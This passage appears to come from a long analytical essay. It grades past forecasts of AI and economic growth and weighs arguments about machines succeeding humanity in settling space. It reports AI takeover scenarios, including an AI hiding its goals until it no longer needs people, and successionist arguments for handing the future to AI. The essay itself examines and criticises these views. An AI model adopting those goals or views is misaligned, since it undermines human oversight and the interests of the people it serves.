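Even 30% accuracy would be far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems fair for the ten-year predictions. The twenty-year ones did much worse. The volunteers judged 52% of them plainly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. He had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. A harsher grader, Dan Luu, puts his accuracy at 7%. The scores depend greatly on whether a grader gives credit for a technology that exists but that few people use.

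Kurzweil's hardware forecast is easier to check. He estimated the brain's computing power at 2×10^16 operations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2023 performed about 4×10^13 operations per second in ordinary arithmetic, and perhaps ten times as many at low precision, so it fell short by a factor of 50 to 500. Even if computing power doubled every year, as he assumed, the forecast would come true six to nine years late.

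Moravec, by contrast, was too cautious about hardware. He estimated that the brain performs only 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, eight years before he expected, and a $700 graphics card passed it in 2017, thirteen years early, but neither advance produced a machine with human abilities. A forecaster who gets the hardware trend right still has to know how much computing a mind needs, and these two forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of 2,000.

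Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but that period ended in 2023 without anything that clearly qualified. His outer limit of 2030 has not passed, so he could still be right. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's Astra model might begin the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. AGI usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, so even if Brockman is right, Astra would not fulfill Vinge's prediction. Good's two guesses, 1978 and 2000, both failed.

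### How long a task can AI finish?

METR tries to measure the trend in AI's abilities directly. For a study published in 2025, it timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly programming, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to early 2025 the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching roughly an hour. Extending the trend is simple:

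horizon after t months = 1 hour × 2^(t/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour. If D is seven, AI reaches month-long tasks in mid-2029. If D is four, it gets there in the second half of 2027.

The seven-month trend has already proved too slow. It implied a horizon of under four hours in March 2026, when METR estimated the best model's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR can't say how much more because it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

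The measure also requires a model to succeed only half the time, which would be too unreliable for many jobs. A computer can score most of METR's tasks automatically, which is not true of most work. A long time horizon in programming also doesn't show that a machine could run a mine on the Moon or win a conflict with humans.

### Hanson's growth modes

Growth models use a much longer record. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output over two million years and described them as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He combined the growth curves of an old mode, x, and a new one, y, with the formula

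output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two add up. The higher a is, the more abrupt the change from one to the other. In his best fit, the change to farming is abrupt (a = 2.4) and the change to industry is very gradual (a = 0.094).

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
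| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The world economy actually doubles in about 15 years. Hanson explains the difference by saying that the change to industry is still under way.

If another growth mode arrives with a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson's popular version in IEEE Spectrum, named machine intelligence as a likely cause. Econlib (2008) quotes its estimates of a speed-up of 60 to 250 times and a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter range roughly follows only if the starting doubling time is 6.3 years, which nobody has observed in the world economy as a whole.

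Hanson also fitted his models to data up to 1900 and checked them against the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. But his preferred model, the one in the table, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry around 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

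His various assumptions produce dates for the next mode ranging from 1963 to 2162, several of which have already passed. Two or three earlier transitions are also very few to generalise from, particularly when the data for the oldest are mostly guesswork.

### Roodman's curve to infinity

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treated history as one accelerating process instead of a series of modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

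dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how much a larger economy speeds up its own growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the solution is

y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

and output becomes infinite at the date t_c.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019. The next doublings would then take 13 years, 9 years and 6 years, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 years, ending in 2060. Roodman's full model, which he fits to data back to 10,000 BC, adds random shocks and the wearing out of equipment. It gives a median date of 2047 for this endpoint, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

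The acceleration comes from technology, because a new idea can improve every factory at once, while a new machine can improve only one. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to four. Reinvesting that output adds four units to each input, making six of each, and output rises to 36. One more round gives 42 units of each input and an output of 1,764.

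Earlier curves of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They apparently chose the exact day as a joke. The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, and population growth, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, has since halved. Hanson's best-fitting curve of this type for world output reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's own model, run on an alternative data set ending in 2000, gave a median date of 2022 for reaching infinity.

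Growth cannot follow a curve to infinity because everything an economy uses is finite. On Roodman's simplest curve, output at the start of 2046 is about 400 times what it was in 2019. If energy use grew in proportion, it would equal about 4% of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Eleven months later, it would be more than twice that sunlight. Moving into space would not keep growth on the curve, since the speed of light limits how quickly anyone can reach new matter.

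The equation also assumes that each new idea spreads instantly, but real inventions take time to build and copy. With any delay, output can become enormous but not infinite. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they recover, the model's explosive growth turned into a collapse. He therefore takes the infinity as a sign that growth is unstable, and thinks either an AI-driven boom or a crash could follow.

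When fitted only to earlier data, his model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it since 1990. On the simple formula, an infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year by 2019, but the economy's doubling since 2000 works out to 3.7% a year.

Economists disagree about how much weight to give this slowdown. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that 120 years of steady growth isn't enough evidence to rule out another acceleration, since growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands. But Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. A country that adds one point a year to a productivity level of 100 grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200, which is the opposite of Roodman's pattern. Their evidence comes from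 economies in which people still do most of the research, so the pattern may not hold if machines take over that work.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before many recent advances. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the findings. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could take over every occupation.

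| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two questions should have similar answers, because a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. According to the survey report, the reason for the large gap is unknown. The gap suggests that the dates depend heavily on how people interpret the question, and a forecast that moves by half a century with the wording can't be much use for planning.

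The direction in which the forecasts changed is more informative. In 2016, researchers forecast that AI would be able to do every task by 2061, 45 years away. By 2024, the forecast date was 18 years away. The researchers had also predicted some nearer milestones too late. In 2016 they expected AI to take about ten years to write a good high-school essay, and it took about seven.

Respondents estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Because the wording combines extinction with a takeover that leaves people alive, the answers don't show which outcome respondents thought more likely.

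Only 10% of those invited replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the surveys' reliability. A check of the 2023 survey did find that most groups responded at similar rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Staff at the leading AI companies now publish less and so receive fewer invitations, which biases the surveys in the other direction.

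In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could favour a pause while giving disaster only a small probability, so this result does not show how likely the researchers think disaster is.

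### Experts against practised forecasters

Experts on AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its future. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's, and found that experts were generally overconfident. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compares experts with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests.

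In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent months debating threats to humanity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that was the median among the AI experts. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. The middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

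In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range questions and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July of that year. The results don't show who was right about extinction, because people who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of it.

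The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the institute suspects that its median expert is underestimating progress.

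Forecasts by a panel of 272 experts, organised by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, will be tested much sooner. According to IDM, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe can mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so an expensive cyberattack could prove the panel right without providing much evidence about an AI takeover.

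### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* combines trends, expert advice and war games into a single month-by-month story. Such a story is unlikely to come true in every detail, since each added detail lowers the probability of the whole. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called 2027 the most likely single year for the main events, but their median dates were later.

In early 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the broader descriptions were on track. For example, they had expected AI agents to solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, and the best models that summer solved about 75%. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until around March 2028.

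This is a good result for a forecast that many readers considered absurd. But the authors graded their own forecast, as Kurzweil did, and 2025 was the least dramatic part of the scenario. Nothing in that year could test whether an AI would hide its goals or wait to act until it no longer needed people.

Forecasts one year ahead are easier to compare. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018. It counts 33 hits, just under half, along with 13 partial successes and 23 misses.

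### Why space forecasts are harder to check

AI forecasts include many milestones that can be checked within a few years, such as a test score or the length of a task. Some forecasts about industry near the Earth also include such milestones. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill published a possible timetable for space colonies, with 10,000 people living in the first by 1988 and at least 200,000 in a larger one by 2008. In 2017 Elon Musk hoped to send people to Mars in 2024, seven years later. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that he now estimates five to seven years, about the same wait as in 2017.

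More careful forecasters have also predicted dates for developments in space. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and the space industry that run to 2050. Brooks (2021) says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that he made them because he saw an immense amount of hype about all three. The deadlines in SpaceX's licence for its orbital data centres will provide another check on such forecasts.

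Predictions of a takeover are harder to check than other AI forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that claims of extinction by AI are not. Her objection is strongest against predictions with no date. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If people are still alive in 2036, that will count slightly against his estimate. If AI does kill everyone, nobody will be left to record that a forecast was correct, so a record of extinction forecasts can contain only misses.

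Interstellar expansion does not yet have milestones, as AI does, that can be used to check forecasts. Forecasters can say what physics permits and roughly how long a journey would take, but a good record of predicting AI benchmark results is little reason to trust their date for the first settlement around another star. Even after a launch, they would probably wait decades for news from the nearest star, and nobody alive today could live long enough to hear back from a mission to another galaxy.

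## Would it be good for machines to inherit space?

Whether people should help machines settle other stars, stop them or make them wait depends partly on whether the machines would have experiences, and partly on whether a future without people could be good at all. A correct forecast that machines will settle other stars isn't enough to decide this.

### What a second's delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to quantify the value of settling space. He estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, and counted every second without them as a loss. These people might be ordinary humans or simulations running on planet-sized computers.

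| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Computing power per star (operations per second) | 10^42 | – |
| Computing power per person (operations per second) | 10^17 | – |
| People per star | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People alive at once | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

The last row is based on an assumed lifespan of about a century. Even at the lower figure, each second of delay means losing nearly a hundred times as many lives as there have been people in history.

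Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing anyone does now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, whereas human extinction would lose everything. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers have mostly kept this half of the argument. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they typically use the phrase for the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong, not the loss from delay.

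### Which assumptions carry the result?

The number of lives hardly affects the choice between speed and safety, because the same lives are at stake either way. The choice depends much more on whose lives count. The table gives the longest wait that would be justified if waiting raised the chance of eventual settlement from 50% to 51%.

| Lives that count | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| All future lives, equally | about 100 million years |
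| All future lives, but worth 1% less for each year of waiting | about 2 years |
| Only people alive now | under 3 years |

The first row uses Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts one in every 5 billion galaxies out of reach. The last row assumes that only survivors benefit and that about 0.7% of people die each year.

Bostrom's conclusion, which belongs to the first row, rests on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so that failing to create a happy person is a loss. Many philosophers reject this because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. He thought they should balance safety against speed, since fast progress might let some people now alive survive long enough to benefit, and he put the chance of that at no less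 than 1%. If nobody now alive could live that long, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He called that a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would no longer be the only thing that matters.

The larger estimate also depends on simulated minds having experiences. If they don't, there could still be 10^23 biological people, so the argument still holds, but only if biological people are among the settlers. If unconscious machines took every star in the supercluster, the whole supercluster would be wasted by Bostrom's standard.

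The argument also requires that settlement be feasible. If it isn't, no lives are lost by waiting, and extinction would prevent only the lives that the Solar System could have supported. But even a one-in-a-million chance of success leaves an expected loss of 10^23 simulated lives for each second of delay. Some readers take that as a reason for urgency, and others as a reason to distrust any method in which a tiny probability can outweigh everything else.

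Total utilitarians have no reason to prefer human lives to equally good machine ones. They would have to count it as a success if an AI replaced everyone and its copies lived happily across the galaxy.

### The case for handing over

Some people do welcome that outcome. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who has won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

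1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The fourth claim is less obvious than it seems, because the smartest people don't run most countries. Even if all four claims are right, they imply only that succession will happen, and Sutton agreed that it could turn out well or badly.

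Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming machine successors. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now making designed minds. People can reproduce without understanding how a mind works, whereas a designer who understands a mind can improve it. "I think we should be proud", he said. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommended meeting the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But engineers trained today's AI systems rather than designing them in this sense, and they understand little of what goes on inside them.

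Sutton also compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who misbehaved. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Patel answered that parents still try to give their children good values, and that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them.

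Robin Hanson goes further and says that AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on Overcoming Bias, he defines a descendant as a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to produce more things like itself. AIs qualify because they inherit human culture. Hanson admits that pebbles kicked into other pebbles technically qualify too, so being a descendant isn't enough to make something worth cherishing. He therefore adds tests of which descendants most deserve support. One is that they do little harm to other descendants, which an AI that killed everyone's children would fail.

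Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build an AI to succeed humanity, but only if it is a "worthy successor", one so capable and morally valuable that they would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025. He asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as a torch that may not be its best carrier. He told them they could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions" instead. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though that doesn't show they agreed with him.

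Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer and space enthusiast, gives a more personal reason in Mindplex. He is too old to go to space, so he hopes to take part through his descendants, and he doesn't much mind whether they are organic or software. He compares the fear of succession to his fear, at age five, that growing up meant dying and being replaced by a stranger. The stranger did replace him, but he still feels he is the same person. The comparison fits an upload better than a separate AI, because the adult grew out of that particular child and remembers being him.

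### What if nobody is there to enjoy it?

Faggella's argument works only if the machines are conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society far richer and more advanced than ours in which nobody is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society even if nobody wanted it. If engineers could recombine the parts of minds, companies would keep whatever arrangement did the most work for the least energy, and that arrangement might not be conscious.

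Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious. An AI trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. If consciousness depends only on a brain's structure, as Dyson assumed, machines could be conscious, but any particular machine might not be. Some defenders of succession make consciousness an explicit condition, as in the title of Faggella's interview with Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

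Anyone who accepts both this condition and Bostrom's arithmetic should be in no hurry. If a century of research raised the chance that our successors will be conscious by one percentage point, the expected benefit would be about 100,000 times the loss from waiting. This counts against "effective accelerationism", a movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to Vox, he wants people to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity.

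Conscious machines could still care about nothing that people value. In *how to make the future better*, MacAskill considers what an AI might do with the universe after taking control: make paperclips, torture simulations of its enemies, or found a civilisation that is alien to us but flourishes on its own terms. He thinks engineers should try to give AI good values partly to make such a civilisation more likely if everything else fails. An AI with good values might also leave humans a sovereign society on Earth.

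Writing in Vox, Sigal Samuel objects to replacing humans even with a flourishing successor. When people say that another species would be more valuable, she asks, "more valuable to whom?" She argues that humans are valuable to humans, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank them lower. A successionist could answer that the machines' lives would be valuable to the machines. That is a good reason to treat existing machines well if they can feel, but a much weaker reason to create them in place of people who would rather go on living.

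### Who has agreed to it?

Moravec's account of machine heirs didn't require anyone's consent. Sutton told Patel that he wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", but this is hard to combine with the first of his four reasons, that nobody can speak for humanity. If that is so, billions of people would have to agree to succession one by one, because nobody could accept it on their behalf. Sutton also pointed out, correctly, that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, but few of them would see that as a reason to give up the influence they have left.

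A researcher at a leading AI company told Samuel that he was "okay with it" if humans don't survive, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Others are resigned to AI taking control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently, and benevolently if all goes well. He said this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but the only alternative he could see was everyone dying.

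Critics call this attitude "handoverism". thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject it, and that Barak wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor other AIs. thezvi also opposes handing over, but considers every alternative either unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence.

In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humans afterwards. According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for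 opposing a future run by digital minds.

AI researcher Hugo de Garis named the two sides in *The Artilect War* (2005), where an "artilect" is an AI vastly more intelligent than any human. As Prisco explains in Mindplex, "Terrans" put the good of humanity first, while "Cosmists" care more about intelligence, life and complexity throughout the universe. These Cosmists share some hopes with the Russian cosmists of Fedorov's time but are a different group. De Garis expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions.

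The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a Cosmist, doubts that merging with machines would satisfy the Terrans as a compromise. He compares adding a human brain to a superintelligence with adding a cockroach's brain to a human. Prisco replies that a small part can shape a large mind, as early childhood shapes an adult. He proposes a different settlement, in which most artilects leave for the stars and the Solar System belongs to unaltered humans, with a kind of embassy for anyone who wants to follow as an upload. The machines would give up little, since the Sun is one of hundreds of billions of stars in the galaxy. But the humans couldn't enforce the agreement, so they would have to trust the machines to keep it.

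The division leaves out people who want humans to settle space. In July 2025, Prisco moderated a debate in which Tipler was ready to leave interstellar travel to AI and the philosopher Stefano Vaj wanted to define humanity to include AI. Prisco reports in Mindplex that the other four speakers insisted biological humans must keep an essential role.

### Would expansion by anyone be a mistake?

Terrans and Cosmists could both be wrong to want minds in space at all. In a 2018 paper in *Futures*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (then publishing as Phil Torres) argued that settlers would split into many species with different bodies, minds and religions, too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Each species would have to fear that another might attack first, as people do in the lawless state Thomas Hobbes described. Torres predicted "perpetual anxiety" at best, and often war.

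The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to this paper in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He objects that aggression comes from natural selection, so minds that no longer evolve by it should lose their aggression. His example is uploads who copy themselves easily and have nothing to fight over. But he also argues that an AI whose goal is to make spaceships would defeat one that makes paperclips and leave more progeny. That is selection too, and Hanson expects it to continue wherever colonies compete for new stars.

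His reply is stronger on distance. He compares the delay in sending messages to the nearest stars with those in ancient empires. He thinks only delays of thousands of years could have the effects Torres fears, so the argument doesn't apply to a colony on Mars.

Ćirković also doubts that interstellar war would ever be worthwhile. Attackers would have to make a long journey that used a lot of resources, defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for, and billions of undefended stars would be available instead. He ridicules Torres's mention of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6×10^50 joules, as much as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy would release.

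Wrecking a planet takes far less. If one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes hit a planet at half the speed of light instead of braking, it would release about 5×10^20 joules, or more than 100,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the nuclear weapons on Earth. A civilization could fear such a strike even if war brought no profit, so Torres's reason for war would remain. Defenders ten light years away would have ten years' warning if they noticed the launch.

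Ćirković's political objection is that diversity will grow on Earth too, where enemies are much closer together. Someone who wants to prevent diversity in space should also want to suppress it at home, which he calls repugnant. But Torres's argument depends on distance as well as diversity, because settlers thousands of light years apart can't share courts and police the way people on one planet can.

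Suffering might also spread with settlement. Writers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk". Torres suggested that someone would run simulations in which billions of conscious beings are in agony, or start new biospheres full of suffering animals. If one in a billion of the 10^38 simulated people in Bostrom's estimate were in torment, there would be 10^29 victims, about 10^19 times the present human population.

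Ćirković answers that happy simulations would outweigh the others "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". That can't be right, because a strict negative utilitarian gives happiness no weight. He argues more convincingly that staying at home wouldn't end the suffering of wild animals on Earth, or prevent aliens from settling the galaxy and treating their own victims worse. How much this last point matters depends on whether aliens exist.

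Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, concentrates on the Solar System in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that enthusiasts overlook that the main use of rockets so far has been to carry nuclear weapons, and that large-scale expansion into space would make war and despotism more likely. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. He would keep scientific missions, arms control and satellites that serve the Earth, but give up colonies for the foreseeable future.

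Ćirković cites a chance of about one in 100 million per year that an asteroid will cause human extinction, which allows a rough check of the asteroid example. If the ability to move large asteroids raised the yearly chance of a deliberate impact by more than that, people would be safer without it. Ćirković instead concludes from this figure that humanity can survive on Earth for only a "minuscule fraction" of the planet's habitable future. But at that rate, the average wait for such an impact is 100 million years, about a tenth of that future. Asteroids are a reason to leave Earth eventually, but there is plenty of time to deal with Deudney's concerns first.

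### An attack on the whole tradition

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres object to the beliefs behind these plans. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they group together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials make up the name. They trace these beliefs to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argue that the promise of a posthuman utopia drives the race to build AGI, while the people building it neglect harm to people now alive. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose instead, because they think nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

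The charge fits some early writers well. Tsiolkovsky wanted inferior forms of life to die out, and Bernal imagined altered humans reducing the numbers of the rest. Others in the bundle have little in common with them. Bostrom's guide to transhumanism defends everyone's right to refuse enhancement, and Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence with present methods. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, replying in 2023 to earlier versions of the argument, complained that it treats rival groups as a single conspiracy and leaves out transhumanism's left-wing tradition. An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, though they can be a good reason to ask who would suffer for a utopia.

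Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, accepts that these people disagree, but describes it as a quarrel over how humanity should end. Some want separate machines to replace us, and others want to become posthuman themselves. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out in both cases, because they would be useless to posthumans and get in their way. Torres's evidence about individuals is thin. It includes Dario Amodei's remark that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", which doesn't mention getting rid of everyone else. Posthumans with even slight goodwill could also spare the Earth while giving up almost nothing, as an AI with a Dyson swarm could.

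Some thinkers look forward to a world without people, and others to people with godlike powers. Sarah Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, makes the humanist objection that both treat present humanity as "something to be left behind". Her objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books on such visions, calls the comparison between transhumanism and antihumanism a "false symmetry".

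### How long could settlement wait?

People who can't agree on what to do with the universe could postpone the decision. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then act on the answer. He calls the middle stage the long reflection and thinks it could last for centuries or more.

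Ord's figures for the expanding universe imply that during a thousand years of reflection, two ten-millionths of the reachable galaxies would become unreachable. The risk of extinction by asteroid in that time would be about one in 100,000. The dangers people create are far greater. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a thousand years, which is why he puts safety before reflection.

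Hanson objects that only a powerful world government could stop everyone on Earth from starting settlement early, and that such a government might never decide that the reflection was over. People alive now would also miss whatever settlement has to offer, which is a serious loss if only their interests count. They needn't miss much else, since medicine could advance and lives could grow longer during the delay.

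MacAskill's proposals in *how to make the future better* are smaller and could begin soon. A new treaty or national law might include a clause that forbids travel beyond the Solar System without international agreement, or permits it only for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because most governments consider the subject remote. Limits on taking resources within the Solar System could come into force automatically, for example once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of Earth's. The second trigger would leave little time, because a space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% of Earth's present economy to all of it in under seven years.

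He also wants major decisions of this kind to expire unless governments renew them. His model is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network. For a law on space, he suggests a term of perhaps 20 years, or a set amount of computation, because 20 years could be a very long time for fast artificial minds. An expiry date keeps a mistake from binding people forever, but it also means everyone knows when the race for space will start, and whoever was strongest on Earth by then would be best placed to win it.
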